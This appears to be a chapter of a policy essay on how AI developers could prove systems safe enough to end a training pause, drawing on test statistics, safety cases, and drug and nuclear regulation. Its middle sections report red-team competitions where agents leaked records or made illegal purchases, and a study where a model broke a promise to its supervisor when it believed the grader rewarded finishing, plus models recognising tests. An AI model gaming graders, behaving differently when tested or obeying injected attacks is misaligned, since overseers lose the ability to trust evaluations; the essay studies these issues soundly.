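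### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails at a task with an unknown probability p, which is the same every time, and suppose the tests are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians conventionally stop believing in luck at 5%, so they look for the value of p at which a clean record has exactly that chance:

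(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who has run n tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the drug may still cause liver failure in up to one patient in 1,000.

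A million clean tests of an AI system are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 per million tasks. If the system carries out a billion tasks a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but a million tests are too few to tell. To be 95% confident that the system fails no more than once a year on average, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion clean tests, which is about as many tasks as the system would carry out in three years of normal use.

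How much this matters depends on the failure. A regulator could accept 3,000 misspelt words a day. People who want a pause are worried about failures that would be unacceptable even once, and passing a million tests gives very weak assurance against those.

### The 340,000-year test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers began to control flight. A common requirement for such systems is a failure rate of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

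In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) did a similar calculation at NASA for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

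Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They took a program from an earlier experiment, in which fixing bugs had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs had been fixed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about another 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

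The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. This works if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Several AI models checking each other's work would probably have the same problem.

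AI developers can test far more copies of a system at once than NASA could. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight system to be tested. A developer with enough chips could run a million copies of a model and collect 3 billion hours in about four months. The number of hours is therefore no longer the main obstacle, though somebody would still have to judge whether all that output was correct, and at this scale the judge would have to be another AI. The rule of three also depends on three assumptions that are doubtful for advanced AI: that the tests are a fair sample of real use, that nobody is deliberately looking for failures, and that the system behaves the same in use as it did in testing.

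### Where the assumptions break

A fair sample is hard to draw because nobody knows which tasks are alike for a model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 easy questions to 18 models. The questions came in groups of four that differed only in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When required to give four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, the same five models succeeded on only 85.8% of groups on average.

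For each of the 12 best models, most groups with any failures (61% to 85%, depending on the model) had them on only one question, and the model solved the other three on all six tries. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, for a total of 78 failures, compared with 11 on the other three questions combined. A tester who had picked one of those three would have seen few failures.

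Repeating a test doesn't help much either, at least with the best model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering a question correctly on one try, and a 97.9% chance of getting it right at least once in four tries. So nearly all its failures were on questions it got wrong every time. A developer who runs 1,000 questions 1,000 times each therefore has far fewer than a million independent tests.

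Testers can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do best on those that people found hardest. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects in pictures. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the writing process, so the failure rates they report are higher than a user would see in ordinary work. This selection doesn't affect the point about near-identical questions.

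All this concerns failures that users run into by accident. The average failure rate is no longer the relevant number when an attacker looks for failures on purpose. If an agent misbehaves on one request in a billion, ordinary users sending a billion requests a day will trigger the failure about once a day, but an attacker who finds such a request can send it repeatedly.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition, held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes, in which almost 2,000 participants tried to make 22 AI models break the rules of 44 simulated workplaces. The forbidden acts included leaking a patient's medical records and making illegal purchases. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 worked, or about one in 29. Every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks that worked on one model often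 worked on others, much like the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

Those models are now long out of date. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition by the same organisers, which covered attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while working. The competition produced a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks across 41 behaviours, but for some combinations of model and behaviour the participants found none. That is encouraging, but it shows only that one group of people failed in one competition. The rule of three can't turn that result into a failure rate, because the next attacker won't draw attacks at random from the same pool.

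A more fundamental problem arises if the model can detect that it is being tested. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores outputs and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. A model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards good behaviour, both kinds of model behave the same way.

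*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy further on invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish.

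A copy of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late copy's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned the grader rewards. A tester who saw only the 9% condition would have recorded the model as fairly honest.

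The result is limited because these copies, unlike released models, did not go through safety training. In a wider set of coding tests, the preference for the grader grew clearly during training on some tasks and only doubtfully on others. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that treated the experiment as a test. GPT-5.5, a much newer model, identified a conflict between grader and user as a test and then sided with the user. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They do show why more tests may not help, since a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass any number of them without showing how it behaves otherwise.

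Finally, the model that was tested rarely stays on the market for long. In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues used several models to write their questions, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. By the time they ran the exam, Google had withdrawn it and was sending its traffic to a successor. A single model's results also vary with its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon met the strict standard on 80.5% of groups when set to reason at length and on 63.1% when set to reason briefly. Newer versions are often better, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was on this exam (74%, against 50% for Fable 5.1), but a developer has to test again to know that.

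This is the worst problem for anyone trying to end a pause, because ending it means allowing systems that nobody has trained yet. Tests of existing models don't sample the behaviour of those future systems. Even within the single training run that produced the promise-breaking figures, the late model was very different from the early one.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers in other fields present test results as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The claim might be that a bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries for ten years, and the evidence might be a test in which it carried 60 tonnes. The engineers then explain why one test supports a claim about ten years, for instance because steel of this kind keeps its strength unless it corrodes. Corrosion could therefore make the claim false,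 so an inspector should check for rust. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a defeater, and a good case lists the defeaters its writers looked for and what they found.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how this method, which six British industries already used, might apply to advanced AI. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must avoid. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and argues that the parts are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either alone or together.

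Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds. The simplest is inability, meaning that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if somebody let it try. Once that stops being true, the developer can argue from control, meaning that safeguards would prevent the system from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do great harm but won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have already found trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI became more powerful.

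They graded sixteen example arguments by how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three criteria. One of the three best arguments relied on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. That argument has become somewhat weaker since 2024 because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, models can act on beliefs about their grader without writing them down.

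They also recommended that critics write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the evaluator hears both sides, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. Both ideas would suit a pause. A condition for ending the pause would be easier to accept if somebody could reimpose the pause later.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped judge the 2025 competition, has since taken up the method. Google DeepMind has published a partial safety case about the risk that a model schemes against its developers, and OpenAI introduced safety cases after its pauses in 2026. Most of this work concerns the release of finished models. Clymer and colleagues thought their framework could be adapted to decisions about training, but the developer would then have to argue that a model that doesn't exist yet is safe, using evidence from smaller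 or older ones. The agency that PauseAI wants would face this task.

### A short case and its weakest point

Suppose a developer wants permission to sell an AI agent that writes software. A regulator worries that the agent will hack other people's computers when that would help it finish a job. After the Hugging Face break-in, the developer can hardly argue that the agent is unable to do this, so it argues that the agent can be trusted not to. Its main claim is that over the next six months the agent will not break into any computer it has no permission to use, and it supports this with four smaller claims.

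| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent never broke in during a million test jobs where doing so would have helped | Logs, which an automated checker has read | The checker overlooked some break-ins |
| B. The test jobs resemble customers' jobs | A comparison with a sample of real jobs | Customers find new uses, or attackers look for failures |
| C. The agent behaves the same when nothing suggests a test | Its written reasoning during the tests | It recognises tests without writing that down |
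| D. Customers get the agent that the developer tested | A digital fingerprint of the model, and new tests after each change | New tools or stored notes alter its behaviour |

The rule of three applies to claim A. It puts an upper bound of about 3 per million jobs on the rate of break-ins in the tests, and the other claims extend that bound to real use. The developer can do something about most of the defeaters by having people check a sample of the logs, and by restricting the agent to familiar kinds of work or retesting it whenever it gets a new tool. Attackers remain a serious problem for claim B, though a competition like that of Zou and colleagues would give some idea of how serious.

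The case is weakest at claim C. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that C is false, and that if it is false, the agent would break in once in every 10,000 real jobs. (Both numbers are invented.) This possibility alone adds 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 break-ins per million jobs, to the rate the regulator should expect. That is more than the 3 per million that the tests could not rule out. If the developer runs 100 million tests without a break-in, the 3 per million falls to 0.03, but the 5 per million stays the same, because an agent that recognises tests would pass the new ones too.

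So past a certain point, a developer gains nothing from more testing of the same kind and needs a different kind of evidence for C. Clymer and colleagues anticipated this, writing that to make a trustworthiness argument, a developer would have to show that the model isn't just waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or find out whether it internally represents its own actions as harmful. They wrote that either would probably take fundamental advances in research.

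### Could interpretability fill the gap?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. If researchers could use it to see whether an agent had recognised a test, they could check claim C directly. As of 2026, they can do this to a limited extent.

Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings by Anthropic. In the first, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of a sample of training episodes, although the prompts didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In the second, researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, and found that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks where cheating is easy differently from tasks where it is hard, a difference that grew over training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation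 of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training scores fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

These methods improve on reading a model's written reasoning, and they can detect hidden awareness of a test, which defeats claim C. But they are much better at defeating the claim than at supporting it. Detecting such awareness gives the regulator a good reason to refuse permission, but if a probe detects nothing, the agent may be unaware of the test or the probe may have missed the signs. Butler and Finelli described a similar asymmetry in flight software, where experiments could show that a model of reliability was wrong but never that it was right in the range that mattered.

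A probe would still be useful if its users knew how often it misses agents that recognise tests. Suppose it detects 80% of them, rarely raises a false alarm, and finds no sign of this in the agent under review. The regulator's doubt about claim C then falls from 5% to about 1%, which no number of extra ordinary tests could achieve. As a result, the expected rate of break-ins from that source falls from 5 per million to about 1 per million.

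To measure the 80%, researchers need models whose real aims they already know. Højmark and colleagues built three to check their own method, which looks at behaviour rather than internal activity. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download from OpenAI, to please a grader, a user or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. But with the model trained to please the user, it pointed slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. The team thinks the training hadn't fully changed that model's aim. They have some evidence for this, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and more varied training reduced the discrepancy. Even so, a regulator would be uneasy about relying on a method whose developers blame the model used to check it when the two disagree.

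A model deliberately trained to have a certain aim also may not resemble one that picked it up by accident in a much larger training run. With a new frontier model, nobody already knows the model's aims, so the findings can't be checked against them. Interpretability can therefore strengthen or defeat a safety case in 2026, but it can't yet establish claim C by itself.

### Whether the judge understands the case

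Someone has to read the safety case and decide whether to accept it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), starts from the concern that a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands the system. In the past, engineers usually had to learn how their system might fail in order to write a good case. Now they are under pressure to release quickly, and AI can write a polished case for them.

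A polished case can even be a warning sign. Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for a case that is coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts, played down dissent or defined the system too narrowly. The developer's case above would look tidier without claim C, and a hurried reader might not notice the omission.

Their remedy is to let outsiders check the decision-maker's understanding as well as the safety case. The decision-maker would sign a statement that they understand the safety case, the system, the decision and why the decision was framed as it was. The decision-maker would then have to demonstrate this by explaining the argument in their own words, predicting what would happen if a piece of evidence turned out to be weak, and finding flaws. Two proposed exercises are defending the case without help from AI and responding to an AI-written argument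 that sounds plausible but contains a logical error.

Barrett and colleagues started from Google DeepMind's partial case and tried the approach on an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working alongside people. They report that the exercise led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They haven't yet given their tests of understanding to anybody, so it is unknown whether officials who pass make better decisions than those who fail. The scheme also lets officials rely on experts for parts they can't follow, provided they justify that trust, but many of the available experts on frontier AI work for the developers.

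The simplest and perhaps most useful step is for decision-makers to list what they do not understand and record whether the decision depends on each item. Officials can usually ignore not knowing how a chip stores numbers, but they can't ignore being unable to judge the evidence for claim C, because the whole case depends on it. Barrett and colleagues would then allow three options: clear up the point, rely on someone else's judgement and justify doing so, or decline to decide. Under a pause until proven safe, declining to decide leaves the halt in place.

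## How does drug approval make the maker prove safety?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to refuse a new drug if it can't tell whether the drug is safe. The law, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lists "insufficient information" as a ground for refusing an application, alongside tests that "do not show that such drug is safe". The FDA never has to prove a new drug dangerous to keep it off the market. Companies still get dozens of new medicines approved in a typical year, so drug law is an obvious model for people who want AI developers to carry the burden of proof.

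### How the burden moved to the maker

The government used to carry the burden of proof. Under the first federal drug law, of 1906, officials had to show that a label was false before they could remove a product, and from 1912 they also had to prove that the seller intended fraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the court death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for the salesman. In 1937 a medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed 107 people. The next year Congress required makers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

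The 1938 law had two large gaps. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so a drug could get through because its reviewer was slow. The law also had the FDA judge new drugs on safety alone. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) describes how the FDA told one company that its studies didn't support its claims for a drug, but let the application take effect.

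In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve it on so little clinical evidence, despite intense pressure from the company. Under the 1938 law she could refuse because Merrell had not shown the drug to be safe, even though she didn't know it caused birth defects. Foreign health officials made that link only in 1961. Thousands of children in other countries were born with malformed limbs. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients without the agency's knowledge.

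Congress closed both gaps in 1962. The FDA now has to approve a drug explicitly, and the maker has to provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A well-controlled trial uses a comparison to separate the drug's effect from wishful thinking and from recoveries that would have happened anyway. This standard is well short of mathematical proof and doesn't require all experts to agree.

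### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

A company that wants to try a drug on people must first send the FDA its animal test results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. A separate review board must also approve the trial, and participants must, with narrow exceptions, give informed consent.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly meant to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 on roughly 300 to 3,000, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, and its partners, found that 52% of drugs in phase 1 passed it, as did 29% in phase 2 and 58% in phase 3. Regulators approved 91% of those that remained. Multiplying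 these rates gives a drug entering phase 1 a 7.9% chance of approval, or about one in 13. The successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated the cost per approved drug at $2.6 billion, including the cost of failures and the returns investors could have earned elsewhere. Their estimate relies on confidential company data.

The FDA can also stop a trial with a clinical hold, which resembles an AI pause more closely than anything else in drug law. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds that include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risk. During a hold, no new patients may receive the drug, and those already taking it normally have to stop. The agency must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered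 every point, the FDA has 30 days to review the response, and the trial may resume only with the agency's permission. A company that disagrees can ask for reconsideration.

So the company knows what it has to fix and who will judge whether the fix is good enough. The FDA must respond by the deadline, but it can refuse to lift the hold, which can last for years if the company has no good reply.

| Stage | What the law asks for | If the FDA does nothing |
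|---|---|---|
| First human trial | Enough information to assess the risk to participants | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| Clinical hold | A complete answer to the listed problems | The hold stays |
| Sale | Adequate tests showing safety, and substantial evidence of effectiveness | The drug stays off the market |
| After approval | Reports of side effects | The drug stays on the market |

After approval, the FDA has to act to remove a drug, and the company is entitled to a hearing. But the agency can withdraw approval without proving harm if new evidence shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe." If there is an imminent danger to public health, the health secretary can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing later.

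### Safe for whom, and for what?

In the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, an official explains that the agency calls a medicine "safe" if its expected benefits outweigh its risks. This judgement applies to the use on the label. A cancer drug that makes patients' hair fall out and damages their immune systems may be safe for people who would otherwise die, but no regulator would approve it for headaches. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

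The comparison also depends on what other treatments are available. Between 1938 and 1962, the law did not yet require drugs to be effective, but the FDA sometimes required it of drugs for deadly diseases that already had a proven treatment. It reasoned that giving patients with these diseases an ineffective drug was unsafe, even if the drug was harmless.

S. 4214 would require AI products to be "safe and effective". If a court read those words as drug law does, a regulator could approve a model with a serious risk, provided its benefits were large enough. Many supporters of a pause would not call that model safe.

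### What 3,000 patients cannot show

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, according to the rule of three. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) that no patient in the trial is affected and the harm goes undetected. If two million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will suffer the harm.

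In 1997 the FDA approved bromfenac, a painkiller sold as Duract, for use of up to ten days. The trials had found no serious liver injuries. Within a year there were reports of four deaths and eight liver transplants, and the maker withdrew the drug. All but one of those 12 patients had taken it for longer than the approved ten days.

Extra cases of a common illness can be even harder to notice than a rare side effect. If 15 of 1,500 patients on a placebo have heart attacks and 18 of 1,500 on the drug do, the difference could easily be chance, but the same increase would mean 2,000 extra heart attacks for every million people who took the drug. Merck's painkiller Vioxx reached the market in 1999. In 2004 a trial found heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, against 26 of 1,299 on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and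 his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The trial was smaller than many phase 3 programmes, but it ran for longer and had a control group.

### One trial or two?

For decades the FDA usually expected two successful trials. In February 2026 its commissioner and a senior official announced that it would normally ask for one, plus supporting evidence such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from similar drugs. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put the cost of one such trial at $30 million to $150 million. They acknowledge that the second trial helped guard against a useless drug passing by luck. The chance of that is 2.5% with one trial, or 250 in 10,000, and about 6 in 10,000 with two (0.025 × 0.025).

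How much this matters depends on how many of the candidate drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and a trial passes 90% of those that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If half the drugs work, one trial passes 450 good ones and about 12 useless ones. If only 10 work, it passes 9 good ones and about 25 useless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the drugs that pass are useless. A second trial would leave about eight good drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA warns in its later draft guidance that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work, and the agency may accept a weaker result where other evidence is strong.

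Prasad and Makary reply that ineffective candidate drugs are now rarer because the biology is better understood, and that two trials with the same poor design can both give the wrong answer. Both points are reasonable, but the change also weakens the evidence on safety. If a company runs one trial of 1,500 patients instead of two and sees no cases of a particular harm, it can rule out only rates above one in 500, rather than one in 1,000. The FDA can still ask for more trials where it needs more evidence on safety.

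The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs was less abrupt than it sounded, since more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had reached the market with one pivotal trial, by BioPharma Dive's count. Former FDA officials still objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The agency announced it in a journal article, without formal guidance or rulemaking, according to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026). In June the FDA followed with non-binding draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Both people who wrote the article have since left the agency, which got another temporary head in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

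Congress didn't change the law for any of this. Since 1997, the law has allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence, and the agency's leaders decided how often to use that option. If the condition for lifting an AI pause required "substantial evidence", whoever ran the regulator would have the same discretion.

### Lives lost to delay, lives lost to bad drugs

A regulator can approve a bad drug or hold back a good one. People harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while people who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it exists. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure both harms in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that new drugs reaching the US market fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards. He concluded that the law did patients more harm than good, equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on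 their drug purchases, because he saw little sign that doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962.

The FDA's review casts doubt on the second half of that argument. By 1984 the agency had found about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective. Peltzman had inferred quality partly from what doctors went on prescribing, and doctors can prescribe an ineffective drug for years. But if a third of the earlier 40 drugs a year were ineffective, about 27 a year still worked, well above the later 16. (The two counts don't cover exactly the same drugs, so this is only a rough check.) Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no such effectiveness rule in the 1960s. Research productivity also fell in Britain, but by less, so the law probably explains only part of the American drop.

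Estimates of lives lost to delay can also be badly wrong. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Other drugs of the same type proved safer and did save lives, so Wardell's concern about delay had merit, though practolol was an unlucky example.

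Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* what limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug would do patients the least harm overall. They weighed the damage from a useless or harmful drug against the damage from the disease when a good drug is rejected. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

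One reply is that the standard also affects which drugs companies develop. If weak evidence is enough for approval, companies have less reason to run good trials, and patients who can already buy a drug have less reason to join one. The calculation treats the supply of candidate drugs as fixed and assumes that a wrong approval harms only the people who take the drug.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

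*Safe Before Sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was the most detailed early attempt to apply this system to AI. It focused on the FDA's rules for new high-risk medical devices, which include software, and proposed that developers of the most capable models prove safety at a series of approval gates. It also recommended that the regulator have access to the developer's evidence, be funded by industry fees, and keep monitoring models after release.

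In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more cautious about copying the FDA. The institute valued the agency's power to keep a product off the market, because that power forces companies to produce information that nobody would otherwise have. It also stressed effectiveness, which most discussions of AI safety leave out. If a regulator weighs benefits against risks, a developer has to show that the benefits are real.

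Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that the regulated product would be hard to define, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, that the harms may spread, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system. They thought better testing and experience with lighter rules could reduce some of these problems. The 2026 Sanders-Casar bill nevertheless adopts the central feature of drug law by requiring federal approval before an advanced system goes into use.

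All these proposals apply most naturally to the release of a finished model. A halt on training comes much earlier.

### What carries over to a halt on training

The procedure is the part of drug approval that transfers best to AI. An AI agency could give written reasons for a halt, list what the developer must fix and answer within a fixed time, as the FDA does with clinical holds. If new evidence emerged, it could reimpose the halt without having to prove that the model was dangerous. The legal standard would also fit, since it depends on what qualified experts could fairly conclude from good studies. That is easier to establish than the "broad scientific consensus" in the Statement on Superintelligence. It is also harder to fake than a company's own assurance.

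The label is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single stated use against which to weigh its risks. Users will also go beyond any list of approved uses as readily as patients took Duract for longer than its label allowed. A regulator could approve a model only for, say, reading X-rays, but the developer would then be selling a narrow product, and approval would provide little evidence about the safety of the underlying model.

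Drug trials also depend on harm being limited to people who accepted the risk. In 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six became critically ill within hours, though all survived. The animal tests had failed to predict this, but the harm stopped at six people because a drug can't escape and copy itself. An AI agent that escapes during a test could harm people who never consented. An early trial of such an agent is comparable to phase 1 only if its containment works, which the developer would have to prove first. A trial also can't have a control group for the worst outcome that campaigners fear.

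Patients take the same molecule in all three phases of a drug trial, so results from 50 people help regulators decide whether to test it on 3,000. A pause on frontier AI could be lifted in similar stages, with developers training a slightly larger model, studying it and asking permission to train the next. But each larger model would be a new product, so evidence from one would apply less directly to the next.

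The biggest difference is that the FDA keeps an unapproved drug off the market, while a ban on training AI would be more like a ban on making the molecule. Chemists don't need the FDA's approval to make a new molecule and test it in a dish, and thousands of trials go on while other drugs wait for a decision. When the FDA refuses a drug, it stops only that product, and work on others continues.

An AI treaty could include an equivalent of drug law's research exemption. It would allow small or well-contained training runs that a regulator could stop at any time, and the results would count towards permission for larger ones. PauseAI leaves room for something like this by letting its proposed agency approve some larger runs for research. The exemption would need close supervision. Merrell was able to distribute thalidomide to nearly 20,000 Americans without approval because the research rules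 were looser at the time.

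## How do nuclear regulators decide that a reactor is safe enough?

Nuclear regulators have to approve reactors without a trial of the worst failure, a meltdown, whereas drug companies can learn about a drug's harms by giving it to volunteers. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires regulators to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) applied that standard until the mid-1970s, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

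### A test that nobody has defined

Congress left "adequate protection" undefined, and according to an American Nuclear Society article, the NRC and the courts have never defined it concretely either. The NRC decides case by case. It treats the phrase as equivalent to "no undue risk" and asks for "reasonable assurance" of this rather than certainty.

The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged an NRC rule on improvements at existing plants, and in 1987 a federal appeals court found the rule unlawful. According to ELR's summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the rule let the agency weigh costs where the Act forbids it. The NRC may consider cost when an improvement goes beyond adequate protection, but not when it decides what adequate protection requires. An owner therefore can't argue that a necessary safeguard is too expensive, whereas the FDA will accept a serious risk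 if a drug does enough good. The court also accepted that adequate protection need not mean zero risk.

Owners meet the test mainly by following the NRC's detailed rules. The agency presumes that a compliant plant is adequately safe, though it can demand more if someone discovers a new hazard. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history written for the agency's safety advisory committee, explains that early regulators could not calculate the probability of an accident, so they made pessimistic assumptions and required several layers of protection, known as defence in depth. A method for calculating the risk of American commercial reactors appeared only in 1975, when dozens were already running.

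### The safety goals

In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Two official inquiries then told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be, and in 1986 it adopted two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of a fatal cancer from all other causes. Guidance that the NRC has endorsed for new designs converts these goals to annual risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

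Engineers can't easily design a pump to meet a limit on neighbours' cancer risk, so the NRC's staff also use targets for the reactor itself. Damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (years of one reactor's operation). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of one in a million reactor-years for all large releases, whether early or not, but didn't define "large". The staff spent several years trying to define it and found that under any definition the limit would be far stricter than the health goals. In 1993 they got permission to stop.

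A company doesn't have to meet any of these numbers to get a licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to be used that way. They use the goals to judge whether the NRC's rules, taken together, are strict enough.

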